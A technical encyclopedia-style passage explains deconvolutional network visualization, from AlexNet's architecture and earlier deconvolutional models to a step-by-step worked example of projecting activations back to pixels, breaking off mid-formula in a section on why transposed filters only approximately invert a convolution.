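# Deconvolutional network visualization and the ZFNet redesign of AlexNet

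## Convolutional networks and AlexNet in 2013

Deconvolutional network visualization is a method for finding which pixels of a photograph caused a chosen response inside a neural network that classifies images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), at New York University, introduced the method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They applied it to AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, and saw faults in its first two layers. They redesigned those layers, and the resulting network, now called ZFNet, made fewer errors.

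AlexNet and ZFNet are both convolutional neural networks (convnets), meaning that their lower layers slide small learned filters across an image. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced the design in 1989, and it did well at reading handwritten digits and detecting faces long before anyone could train it on a million photographs. By 2013 convnets were the best method for photographs too, but nobody had a good account of why they worked. Zeiler and Fergus found this scientifically unsatisfactory, and they also objected that without such an account, designers could improve a convnet only by trial and error.

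### How a convolutional layer works

A filter is a small array of weights, which are numbers that the network learns in training. Suppose that a grey image $x$ has five rows and five columns of pixels, with 0 for black and larger numbers for brighter pixels, and that the filter $w$ has two rows and two columns:

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&3&3\\0&0&2&3&3\\0&1&3&3&0\\0&2&3&3&0\\1&3&3&0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

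To apply the filter, the network lays it over a 2×2 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the four products. For the patch in the top two rows and the second and third columns, the sum is −0 + 1 − 0 + 2 = 3. This filter subtracts the left column from the right one, so it gives a large number wherever the image gets brighter from left to right. Sliding it over all sixteen positions gives the first grid below. The network then applies rectification (ReLU), the function max(x, 0), which sets the three negative responses to zero and gives the second grid.

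$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3&3&0\\1&4&1&-3\\3&3&0&-6\\4&1&-3&2\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&3&3&0\\1&4&1&0\\3&3&0&0\\4&1&0&2\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second grid is a feature map, the responses of one filter at every position, and each number in it is an activation. The last step, max pooling, shrinks the map by keeping only the largest activation in each small region, here a 2×2 square. Pooling makes the layers above less sensitive to small shifts in the image, but it also throws information away. The 4 at the top left of the pooled grid could have come from any of the four positions in its square, so the output alone is not enough to undo the pooling.

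The filter above moved one pixel at a time, a stride of 1. With a stride of 2, it would stop only at the first and third positions in each direction and return 0, 3, 3 and 0. This would take a quarter of the computation but skip both 4s, the strongest responses in the image.

A colour photograph consists of three planes of numbers (red, green and blue), so a filter applied to it has three planes of weights. A layer applies many filters, each of which produces one feature map, and a filter in the next layer normally spans all of these maps.

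Some layers add a step that Zeiler and Fergus call contrast normalization, which scales down an activation when neighbouring feature maps are also active at the same position. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that describes AlexNet, give the formula. If $a^i$ is the activation in map $i$ at some position, the normalized value is

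$$b^i=\frac{a^i}{\left(2+10^{-4}\sum_j (a^j)^2\right)^{0.75}}$$

where the sum runs over five adjacent maps, with map $i$ in the middle. An activation of 100 becomes about 44 if the other four maps have zeros there, and about 23 if they all have 100 too. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought "brightness normalization" the more accurate name, because the formula does not subtract an average.

The top layers of a convnet are fully connected: nothing slides, and each unit has a separate weight for every number in the layer below. The last of these layers produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities,

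$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training starts from random weights. For each batch of labelled images, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the correct labels, and the training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that raises that probability. No person chooses what a filter detects, so anyone who wants to know has to examine the filter after training.

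### The ImageNet competition

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University started the project in 2006, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled the photographs. In 2010, Li launched a yearly competition that used part of the collection. The 2012 competition used 1,000 classes, with 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning and 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers withheld.

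The usual measure is top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is not among the five classes the system ranks as most probable. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. Allowing five guesses is reasonable because a photograph often shows several things but has only one label. Krizhevsky and colleagues point to images labeled "grille" and "cherry" in which the intended subject is unclear even to a person.

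In 2012 the Toronto team entered AlexNet under the name SuperVision and won by about ten percentage points. The results page of ImageNet (2012) lists its error as 16.4% using only the supplied training data and 15.3% using extra data. A team from the University of Tokyo came second with 26.2%, followed by Oxford with 27.0% and a French team from Xerox and INRIA with 27.1%. AlexNet learned its features from raw pixels, whereas these three teams trained relatively simple classifiers on hand-designed image features such as SIFT, which describes the edge directions in a small patch.

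AlexNet has several reported error rates, which are easy to confuse. A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the validation images. Averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered this to 16.4%. The winning 15.3% came from seven networks, two of which had an extra convolutional layer and had first trained on the full 15-million-image collection. The 18.2% is the baseline for judging a change to the architecture, because averaging and extra data would help almost any design.

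### AlexNet's layers

AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. The sizes below come from the 2012 paper, except for the weight counts and the first grid, which follow from the filter sizes.

| Layer | Filters or units | What each one reads | Grid of responses | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 11×11 pixels × 3 colours, stride 4 | 55×55 | 35,000 |
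| 2 | 256 | 5×5 × 48 maps | 27×27 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 | 3×3 × 256 maps | 13×13 | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 | 3×3 × 192 maps | 13×13 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 | 3×3 × 192 maps | 13×13 | 442,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 | all 9,216 pooled values from layer 5 | none | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 | all of layer 6 | none | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 | all of layer 7 | none | 4.1 million |

Layers 1 and 2 are each followed by normalization and then max pooling, and layer 5 is followed by max pooling alone. The pooling regions are 3×3 with a stride of 2, so they overlap slightly. The network has 61 million weights, consistent with the 60 million that Krizhevsky and colleagues report. About 96% of them are in the fully connected layers. Fewer than one in a thousand are in the first layer, which matters most for Zeiler and Fergus's later work.

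The depths of 48 and 192 in the third column result from limited GPU memory. A GTX 580 graphics card had 3 GB, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky split the filters evenly between two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Each filter in layer 2 therefore takes input from only the 48 maps on its own card, out of 96 in layer 1. Layers 4 and 5 have the same restriction, while layer 3 and the fully connected layers take input from both cards. The filter depths in the 2012 paper show that the sparsely connected layers were 2, 4 and 5, although Zeiler and Fergus describe them as 3, 4 and 5.

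The first-layer dimensions in the AlexNet paper are inconsistent. The stated input is 224×224 pixels, but an 11-pixel filter moving in steps of 4 does not fit evenly into 224. The stated count of 253,440 neurons also doesn't match 96 maps of 55×55, which would make 290,400. People who rebuild the network therefore have to choose a fix. The notes to a reimplementation by mbrukman list the two usual ones, an input of 227×227 or three pixels of zero padding around the 224×224 input. Such rebuilt versions were long the most common form of AlexNet in public code collections. According to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the Computer History Museum released the original 2012 code only in March 2025, after five years of work with Google, which had come to own it.

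The Toronto group arrived at these numbers largely by trial and error. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house and spent about a year adjusting its parameters and retraining it. A single training run took five to six days. The paper reports the effects of some of the choices. Normalization lowered top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points and overlapping pooling lowered it by 0.3, while removing any one of the middle layers raised top-1 error (the share of images for which the single best guess is wrong) by about 2 points. The paper gives no comparison or reason for the first layer's 11×11 filters and stride of 4.

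### Looking inside a convnet before 2013

The first layer was the only part of AlexNet whose filters people could view directly as pictures. Each filter has 11×11×3 weights, one for each pixel and colour, so rescaling the weights to the display range produces a small colour picture. A filter's response is the sum of the products of weights and pixel values. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, a scaled copy of the filter produces the largest response, so a filter that looks like a diagonal stripe responds most to diagonal stripes.

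Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 of AlexNet's first-layer filters. Most show stripes of various widths and directions, and others show blobs of colour. The filters were mostly colourless on one of the two graphics cards used for training and mostly coloured on the other. This split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights.

Filters from the second layer up can't be displayed as colour images. A second-layer filter is a block of 5×5×48 weights, and each of the 48 planes applies to the output of a first-layer filter after rectification, normalization and pooling, not to a colour channel. One can print the block as 48 grey squares, but it is hard to see anything in them.

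A second-layer filter has no fixed pixel template, which could be found by multiplying the two layers' weights together if every step between them were linear, because rectification and max pooling are nonlinear. Which first-layer activation survives the pooling depends on the image, as with the 4 in the worked example, so the pixels that reach a second-layer filter, and their weights, change from one image to the next. The area of the image that affects a single activation also grows quickly with depth, from 51×51 pixels in layer 2 of AlexNet to 163×163 in layer 5.

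Krizhevsky and colleagues also examined the last hidden layer by treating its 4,096 activations as a description of an image and searching the training set for the images with the closest descriptions. For a photograph of an elephant, the search returned other elephants in various poses, with little pixel-by-pixel resemblance to the original. This is good evidence that the layer as a whole captures something about objects, but it does not show what any single unit responds to or reveal anything about the intermediate layers.

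For single units, researchers had two main approaches. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent described the first in a technical report from the University of Montreal in 2009. They kept the weights of a trained network fixed and changed the image. Starting from some initial image $x$, one computes how the activation $a(x)$ of the chosen unit would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that increases it,

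$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats until the activation stops growing. The final image is the unit's preferred input, or at least a local best.

Zeiler and Fergus had two objections. The first was that the procedure needs a careful choice of starting image. In a network with rectification, if the unit's output is zero for the starting image and all images close to it, the derivative is also zero and gradient ascent cannot start. The second was that a single best image gives no information about the unit's invariances, the changes to the input that leave its activation high. A unit might respond to a dog's face only from the front, or from any angle, and the optimized image could look the same in both cases.

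Quoc Le and colleagues had tried to fill this gap in 2010, extending an idea of Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott. They examined how the activation falls off around the best image $x^*$. Near a peak, the change for a small shift $d$ is approximately

$$a(x^*+d)\approx a(x^*)+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. Directions in which the activation barely drops are directions of invariance. Zeiler and Fergus replied that the invariances of higher layers are far too complex for a quadratic formula. This seems right. Two photographs of dogs in different poses are far apart as lists of pixels, and the images halfway between them are double exposures, which need not excite the unit at all. A formula that describes the neighbourhood of one peak has no way to represent the other.

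The second approach, which needs no optimization, is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record where a given unit responds most strongly, and cut out those patches. Jeff Donahue and colleagues did this for higher layers in 2013, at about the same time as Zeiler and Fergus's work appeared. The patches show a unit's invariance because the reader can see how different the inputs that excite it can be. But Zeiler and Fergus argued that they don't show which structure inside each patch excited the unit. If all the patches show a car on a road, the unit may be responding to the wheels, the windscreen or the asphalt.

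Zeiler and Fergus did not compare either method with their own experimentally, so these objections rest on argument alone. The objection about patches looks stronger, at least for the upper layers, because the patch behind a layer-5 activation covers about half of the image and does little to narrow down the cause. A researcher could partly answer the objection about invariance by starting the optimization from many different images and comparing the results. But those results would still be synthetic pictures, which would not explain why the unit responded to a particular photograph.

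## Deconvolutional networks before 2013

The 2013 visualization method came from the deconvolutional network, a model that learns features from photographs without labels. The model learns by reconstructing each photograph from its features, so it needs a way to map features back to pixels. Zeiler, Fergus and two colleagues published the first version in 2010. Zeiler later dropped the model but kept this mapping and used it to examine convnets.

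### Rebuilding an image from feature maps

In *Deconvolutional Networks*, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues wanted to learn features more complex than edges, such as corners, curves and parallel lines. A convnet applies filters to an image to get feature maps, while a deconvolutional network applies filters to feature maps to get an image. Each activation adds a copy of its filter, scaled by the activation, to the image at the matching position, and overlapping copies add up.

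Training has to find both the filters and the feature maps. For an image $y$ with colour channels $y_c$, the model minimizes the cost

$$C(y)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_c\Big\|\sum_k z_k * f_{k,c}-y_c\Big\|_2^2+\sum_k |z_k|^p .$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $f_{k,c}$ is the $k$-th filter's plane of weights for colour $c$, and $*$ is convolution, the copying and adding described above. The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the rebuilt image and the real one. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, each raised to the power $p$, which is usually 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reconstruction error relative to the penalty. Each image has its own feature maps, but all images share the same filters.

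The reconstruction error alone would not determine the maps. With a 100×100 image and nine 7×7 filters, the maps contain 101,124 activations but the image has at most 30,000 pixel values, so countless sets of maps would reconstruct it perfectly. The model could copy the image pixel by pixel and learn nothing about it. The penalty prevents this by favouring maps that are mostly zeros.

For example, a model with two filters, (1, 1) and (1), and $\lambda=p=1$ might have to rebuild a row of four grey pixels, 0, 3, 3, 0. A single activation of 3 for the first filter rebuilds the row exactly, with a penalty of 3. Two activations of 3 for the second filter also rebuild it exactly, but with a penalty of 6. The sum of the error term and the penalty is lowest when the first filter has a single activation of 2.5. This produces 0, 2.5, 2.5, 0, with an error term of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5. The penalty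 thus favours the filter that captures the larger pattern, but it also makes the rebuilt row slightly too faint.

Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, called inference, the program holds the filters fixed and finds the best feature maps for each image. In the second, it holds the maps fixed and adjusts the filters by gradient descent to lower the loss over all images.

Inference is the harder step, because changing one activation changes what its neighbours have to account for. Zeiler and colleagues gave each activation $z$ a partner $x$. The reconstruction error depends on $z$, the sparsity penalty depends on $x$, and an extra term $\frac{\beta}{2}(z-x)^2$ pulls the two together. If $z$ is fixed and $p=1$, the best partner is

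$$x=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,\max\!\left(|z|-\tfrac{1}{\beta},\,0\right),$$

which moves $z$ towards zero by $1/\beta$ and stops there. If $x$ is fixed, the best $z$ solves a system of linear equations. The program switches between these two calculations and multiplies $\beta$ by six after each round. With the published settings this takes seven rounds, by which time the partners are nearly equal.

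The team used each layer's feature maps as input to the next so that later layers could learn larger features. They trained one three-layer model on photographs of fruit and vegetables and another on city scenes. In both models, the first layer learned edges, the second learned corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third learned more varied structures such as boxes and sets of parallel lines. The city model learned mostly horizontal and vertical structures.

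### A model without an encoder

A convnet with the two filters from the example would return 3, 6, 3 for the first and 0, 3, 3, 0 for the second, giving five non-zero responses where the deconvolutional network has one. The convnet computes each response separately, whereas the deconvolutional network's features compete to account for the same pixels. Researchers call this competition "explaining away".

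Many unsupervised models of the time combined an encoder, which quickly estimates features from an image, with a decoder, which turns features back into an image. A deconvolutional network has only a decoder, unlike a convnet, which has only an encoder. Zeiler and colleagues left out the encoder because they hoped that solving for the features directly would give better results than a quick estimate.

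This made the model slow. For a 150×150 image, inference took 2.5 seconds in the first layer, 10 in the second and 55 in the third. A convnet needs only one pass of filtering, rectification and pooling, with no search.

The evidence that the 2010 features were better was modest. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories, a classifier using them scored 66.9% accuracy after training on 30 images per category. The same kind of classifier scored 64.6% with hand-designed SIFT features, and an earlier feed-forward convnet had scored 65.6%. The 1.3-point lead over the convnet was only slightly larger than the stated uncertainty of about one point on each figure.

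### Why pooling needed switches

The 2010 model had no pooling. Zeiler and Fergus added it in December of that year in *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010), and Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus developed the design further in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning* (2011). They used pooling because corners and object parts vary much more than edges do. A model with a separate filter for every arrangement of a T-junction would need far too many filters, whereas pooling lets one filter cover many slightly different arrangements.

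They also changed what each layer had to rebuild. In the first version, the second layer rebuilt the maps of the first layer and the third layer rebuilt those of the second. Errors accumulated on the way up, and nothing tied the upper layers directly to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus argued that this was too weak a constraint to produce good filters. In the new version every layer had to rebuild the image itself, so the cost for layer $l$ became

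$$C_l(y)=\frac{\lambda_l}{2}\,\|R_l z_l-y\|_2^2+\sum_k|z_{k,l}|,\qquad R_l=F_1U_1F_2U_2\cdots U_{l-1}F_l .$$

The operator $R_l$ projects the maps $z_l$ down to the pixels, and its factors are applied from right to left. Each $F$ convolves the maps with one layer's filters, and each $U$ undoes one pooling step.

Pooling was difficult to undo because a pooled value carries no record of where it came from. The team therefore stored the position of the largest activation in each pooling region and called this position a switch. Unpooling puts the value back at that position and fills the rest of the region with zeros. In the earlier worked example, the switch for the 4 at the top left of the pooled grid would be the lower right position of the square it came from. The 2011 model also pooled across neighbouring feature maps, so its switches recorded which map the value came from as well as the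 row and column.

With the switches fixed, $R_l$ is linear, which simplifies inference. The program reconstructs the image, subtracts the real one and sends the difference up through the transpose of $R_l$, which filters and pools at each layer. It then corrects the activations, shrinks them towards zero and updates the switches. Ten iterations per layer were enough. Inference through four layers took 1.25 seconds per image, compared with 16.7 seconds for the December 2010 version.

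Other models had reversed pooling by putting each value at the centre of its region or spreading it evenly across the region. Zeiler and colleagues tried both in their 2011 model. Central placement made the rebuilt images jittery, and even spreading blurred them. When they also discarded the record of which map a value came from, the objects became badly deformed. Recognition accuracy also fell, so the switches held information that the pooled values lacked.

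In an earlier model by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, the encoder also output the pooling locations for the decoder to use. Zeiler compares switches to this model in his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014). *Differentiable Pooling for Hierarchical Feature Learning* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2012) describes both as separating "what" a feature is from "where" it is.

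### Projecting single activations in 2011

Because switches differ from one image to the next, the same fourth-layer activation can represent quite different pixels in two photographs, so a classifier cannot simply compare the fourth-layer maps. The 2011 team instead took the 50 strongest fourth-layer activations in each image, projected each one separately down to the first layer, and gave the classifier the resulting maps. Together with the ordinary first-layer features, these maps raised accuracy on Caltech-101 to 71.0%, from 67.8% for the first-layer features alone.

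They used the same operation to see what the model had learned. For each feature map, they found the strongest activation in the training set and projected it to pixels using the switches from the image that produced it. For some maps they did this for the 25 strongest activations, to show how much the pattern varied. The projections from the fourth layer looked like fairly complete objects. This procedure is close to the one used in 2013, but this model was trained to reconstruct images, so it is less surprising that its features looked like pieces of images.

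### The first use on a convnet

Zeiler explains in the thesis why he moved on to convnets. He and Fergus had tried to improve classification by adding a term for the correct labels to the cost, but balancing it against reconstruction and sparsity was too difficult and made the model unstable. Repeating the optimization for millions of images was also too slow, and storing all their feature maps and pooling positions took too much memory. AlexNet's success at about the same time gave him another reason to switch.

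The change was fairly easy because the two kinds of network use the same operations in opposite directions. Apart from rectification and normalization, a convnet's forward pass is the transpose of $R_l$, filtering and pooling from the pixels upwards. A trained convnet's filters and the switches recorded for an image are therefore enough to build $R_l$ without further training.

Zeiler and Fergus first did this in January 2013, in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They proposed reducing overfitting by having a network pick one activation at random from each pooling region, with larger activations more likely to be picked. Their standard network had three convolutional layers of 64 filters each. To illustrate the method, they projected the third-layer maps for a picture of a horse back to pixels. They do not name this network's training set, but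 it was almost certainly CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, including horses.

The projection showed many of the picture's edges with max pooling but no recognizable structure with average pooling. Stochastic pooling gave results similar to max pooling, with small local distortions that varied between random draws. Zeiler and Fergus also tested choosing the positions without regard to the activations.

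These projections started from the third-layer maps as a whole, so they showed how much of the horse the network had preserved but not what any one filter responded to. In their November 2013 paper, Zeiler and Fergus returned to the 2011 practice of projecting one activation at a time, with every other activation in its layer set to zero. They chose the strongest activations of each feature map across many photographs and applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet. They also called the downward path a deconvnet, and stressed that it did no learning and served only as a probe.

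Zeiler and Fergus also added rectification on the way down. The January paper mentions only unpooling and filtering. In November they reasoned that a convnet's rectified maps never contain negative values, so a valid reconstruction of them should not either. They had tried such a constraint in a different setting in 2012, when they barred negative values from a deconvolutional network and its error on handwritten digits fell from 2.32% to 0.84%, according to Zeiler's thesis.

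Unpooling became less exact with convnets. During inference, the 2011 model set every activation to zero except the largest in each pooling region, so unpooling could restore its maps completely. In a convnet, the smaller activations can be nonzero before pooling discards them, and the switches can restore only the position of the largest.

### A misleading name

Deconvolution normally means undoing a convolution, as when a program recovers a sharp photograph from a blurred one. The name suited the 2010 model, which started from an image and found the feature maps that produce it when convolved with the filters. Zeiler and colleagues solved this deconvolution problem by adapting algorithms for image deblurring. The 2013 deconvnet kept the name, although it maps features to an image and does not solve a deconvolution problem.

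The deconvnet's filtering step is the transpose of the convnet's convolution. It spreads each response over the inputs that contributed to it, in proportion to the filter's weights. If a matrix $F$ represents the convolution, the step uses $F^{\top}$, with rows and columns exchanged, rather than an inverse $F^{-1}$, which would recover the input. For example, the filter (1, 1) turns the row 0, 3, 3, 0 into the responses 3, 6, 3. Given that the first pixel is 0, subtraction recovers the others, as 3 − 0 = 3, 6 − 3 = 3 and 3 − 3 = 0. The transposed convolution instead adds overlapping copies of the filter, each multiplied by a response, and gives 3, 9, 9, 3.

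Zeiler's thesis of January 2014 still introduces the transposed filters as a way to "invert" the filtering. In the version of the visualization paper published later that year, Zeiler and Fergus wrote "approximately invert". Even this overstates how closely the arithmetic reverses the filtering, but the operation can be useful without being an inverse. Applied to the middle response alone, the transposed filter gives 0, 6, 6, 0, which correctly locates the two pixels that produced the response but gets their brightness wrong.

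## How an activation is projected back to pixels

The deconvnet starts from one activation that a particular photograph has produced in a trained convnet and works back through the layers to the pixels. At each layer it unpools, rectifies, and then applies transposed versions of that layer's filters. The result is an image the size of the photograph, blank outside the area that can affect the activation.

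### The algorithm

On the way up, the convnet works as usual. Let $p_{l-1}$ stand for the maps that layer $l$ receives, so that $p_0$ is the photograph. The layer computes

$$z_l=W_l\,p_{l-1}+b_l,\qquad r_l=\max(z_l,0),\qquad (p_l,s_l)=\text{pool}(r_l).$$

The matrix $W_l$ applies all the layer's filters at every position. The vector $b_l$ holds the biases, the learned constants added to each filter's responses. Pooling returns the largest value in each region, $p_l$, and that value's position, the switch $s_l$. The deconvnet needs the switches, though classification uses only the pooled values.

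To project an activation $h$ from layer $L$, the program does the following, with hats marking quantities on the way down:

1. Run the photograph through the convnet and store the switches of every pooling layer.
2. Set every activation in layer $L$ to zero except $h$, in all feature maps and at all positions. Call the result $\hat p_L$.
3. Unpool: $\hat u_l=U_{s_l}\,\hat p_l$.
4. Rectify: $\hat r_l=\max(\hat u_l,0)$.
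5. Apply the transposed filters: $\hat p_{l-1}=W_l^{\top}\,\hat r_l$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the layer below, down to layer 1. The last result, $\hat p_0$, is the projection.

Step 2 isolates one activation. If the program kept the others too, the picture would mix the patterns behind all of them.

Step 3 puts each value back where the convnet found it, so that the parts of the pattern keep their arrangement. For a pooling region $i$ and a position $q$ in the larger map,

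$$\hat u_l(q)=\begin{cases}\hat p_l(i)&\text{if } q=s_l(i)\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Zeiler and colleagues expressed this as a matrix in 2011. With the switches fixed, pooling is a matrix $P_s$ of zeros and ones that selects the maxima from a map, and unpooling is its transpose, $U_s=P_s^{\top}$.

Step 4 sets negative values in the reconstructed maps to zero, so that they contain none, like the convnet's own rectified maps. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) writes this step as $\hat r=\hat u\cdot\mathbf 1(\hat u>0)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. The test applies to the signal coming down, $\hat u$, regardless of the convnet's response at that position on the way up. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the test that backpropagation uses, which keeps values only where the convnet's own response was positive,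 but found the resulting pictures "significantly less clear".

Step 5 needs no new weights because it spreads each value through the convnet's own filters. Earlier models also used one set of filters in both directions. Zeiler compares the step to an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) whose encoder and decoder share weights.

In AlexNet, a projection from layer 5 starts with a pooled 6×6 map, and unpooling places the chosen value in a 13×13 map. Layers 3 and 4 have no pooling, so there the program only rectifies and filters. The transposed filters of layers 5, 4 and 3 lead back to the pooled maps of layer 2. Unpooling enlarges these to 27×27, and the transposed filters of layer 2 lead to the pooled maps of layer 1. Unpooling enlarges those to 55×55, and the first-layer filters turn them into a 227×227 colour image. The three unpooling steps use 122,464 switches, each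 of which records one of nine positions.

### A worked example

This example uses a one-dimensional network small enough to show every number. The input is a row of five pixels, (1, 3, 0, 2, 1). The first layer has three filters, A = (1, −1), B = (−1, 1) and C = (−1, −1), followed by rectification and max pooling over pairs. If the two values in a pair are equal, the switch records the first position. The network has no biases or normalization.

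| Way up | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter responses | −2, 3, −2, 1 | 2, −3, 2, −1 | −4, −3, −2, −3 |
| After rectification | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After pooling | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Switches (positions) | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

The second layer has a single unit, which computes $h=A_1-A_2+B_1+C_1$ from the pooled values. Here $h=3-1+2+0=4$.

On the way down, the program starts with the value 4. The second layer has no pooling and 4 is positive, so unpooling does not apply and rectification leaves the value unchanged. The transposed filter multiplies 4 by each of the unit's weights, which are 1 and −1 for the two values of A, 1 and 0 for the two values of B, and 1 and 0 for the two values of C. The program then applies all three steps in the first layer.

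| Way down | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal at the pooled maps | 4, −4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| After unpooling | 0, 4, 0, −4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| After rectification | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| After the transposed filter | 0, 4, −4, 0, 0 | −4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | −4, −4, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, each remaining 4 adds a copy of its filter, multiplied by 4, at the pixels the filter covered. The projection is the sum of the three rows of pixels, **(−8, 4, −4, 0, 0)**.

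The projection has its only positive value at the second pixel, with negative values on both sides. This fits both the photograph, where the second pixel is the brightest, and the unit, which adds up a rise (B) and a fall (A) in brightness.

Two details fit less well. The fall in brightness from the fourth pixel to the fifth gave $A_2=1$ and lowered $h$ from 5 to 4, but the projection is blank there because rectification removed the −4. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes this as discarding negative evidence. Also, filter C gave no response to this input and contributed nothing to $h$, but it still changed the projection, which would have been (−4, 8, −4, 0, 0) without it. The unit has a positive weight for $C_1$, so the signal arriving at C was positive and passed the test in step 4.

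The size of the starting value affects only the contrast of the picture. Starting from 1 instead of 4 would have made every number on the way down a quarter as large, giving (−2, 1, −1, 0, 0).

### Flipped filters

Zeiler and Fergus write that in practice transposing means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally, which is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. A filter with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives the responses $z_i=w_1x_i+w_2x_{i+1}$. Pixel $i$ therefore affects response $i$ through $w_1$ and response $i-1$ through $w_2$. When the signal returns, the pixel receives

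$$\hat x_i=w_2\,\hat r_{i-1}+w_1\,\hat r_i ,$$

which is again a sliding filter, with its weights in reverse order. A program can therefore use the same fast convolution code in both directions.

For filter A in the example, the rectified map is 0, 4, 0, 0 and the flipped filter is (−1, 1). The program has to produce five pixels from four responses, so it first adds a zero at each end of the map. Sliding the flipped filter over 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 then gives 0, 4, −4, 0, 0, as in the table. Zeiler explains the general rule in an appendix to his thesis. If the filter stays inside the image in the forward pass, it has to extend past the edges of the map in the projection back, and the reverse also holds.

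If a layer has several maps or a stride above 1, its transpose involves more than flipping the filters. To get the red part of a projection in AlexNet, the program applies the flipped red plane of each first-layer filter to that filter's map and adds the 96 results. Neighbouring responses in this layer correspond to positions four pixels apart, so the program inserts three zeros between them before applying the flipped filters.

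### Shared maxima and ties

Zeiler and Fergus's description leaves some questions open for anyone reproducing the method, including how to handle several switches that point to the same position. This can happen because AlexNet and ZFNet both pool over 3×3 regions with a stride of 2, so neighbouring regions share a row or a column. The centre of a region belongs to that region alone, but away from the border of the map, the middle of a side belongs to two regions and a corner belongs to four. A large activation at a shared position can be the maximum of several regions, and the switch for each of those regions then points to it.

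Suppose a map contains 1, 2, 5, 0, 3 and the regions are three positions wide with a stride of 2. Both regions have their maximum at the 5 in the middle. If the two regions receive signals of 4 and −1 from above, the program could add them and put 3 in the middle. It could also let one overwrite the other, leaving either 4 or −1, and rectification would turn the −1 into 0.

In the 2011 model the pooling regions did not overlap, so this problem could not arise. The 2011 definition of unpooling as the transpose of pooling implies adding, and so does backpropagation. Overwriting restores the original map better, since adding would turn the two pooled 5s into a 10. Adding still seems better for a projection, because the shared activation influenced the layer above through both regions.

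Another open question is how pooling breaks ties. Rectification sets many responses to exactly zero, so a pooling region often contains only zeros and has no single maximum. The choice of switch does not affect the forward pass, but it can change the projection. If ties in the worked example went to the second position, the signal for filter C would land one pixel further to the right, and the projection would be (−4, 4, −8, 0, 0).

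### Biases, normalization and display

The projection back to pixels ignores biases. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualization methods, gives formulas for both directions and includes a bias only in the forward pass. A true inverse would subtract the bias. If a unit's weighted inputs add up to 1 and its bias is 3, its activation is 4, and the deconvnet projects all 4 even though 3 of it came from the bias.

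The deconvnet also skips contrast normalization, which AlexNet and ZFNet apply in their first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus mention this in the 2014 version of their paper without giving a reason. Normalization scales down an activation when neighbouring maps are active, so one of two equal activations can reach the next layer at roughly half the strength of the other. The deconvnet leaves out these scale factors, so the picture exaggerates the weakened activation relative to the other. Because the factors are all positive, leaving them out mainly affects how strongly the parts of a pattern appear and has less effect on where they appear.

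The program does not rectify the final result, so a projection can contain negative pixel values, as in the worked example. The convnet's input also contains negative values, because Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average training image from each photograph. Displaying a projection requires shifting and rescaling its values, so the absolute brightness in a printed projection means little. Zeiler and Fergus also enhanced the colour contrast in their figure of features developing during training.

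### Why the transpose is only an approximate inverse

The transposed filters would recover a layer's input exactly only if the filters met a strict condition. Tai and E (2015), in *Multiscale Adaptive Representation of Signals*, take it from the theory of wavelets, which are families of small filters for breaking up a signal and rebuilding it. For filters $a_1,\dots,a_m$ with a stride of 1, the condition is

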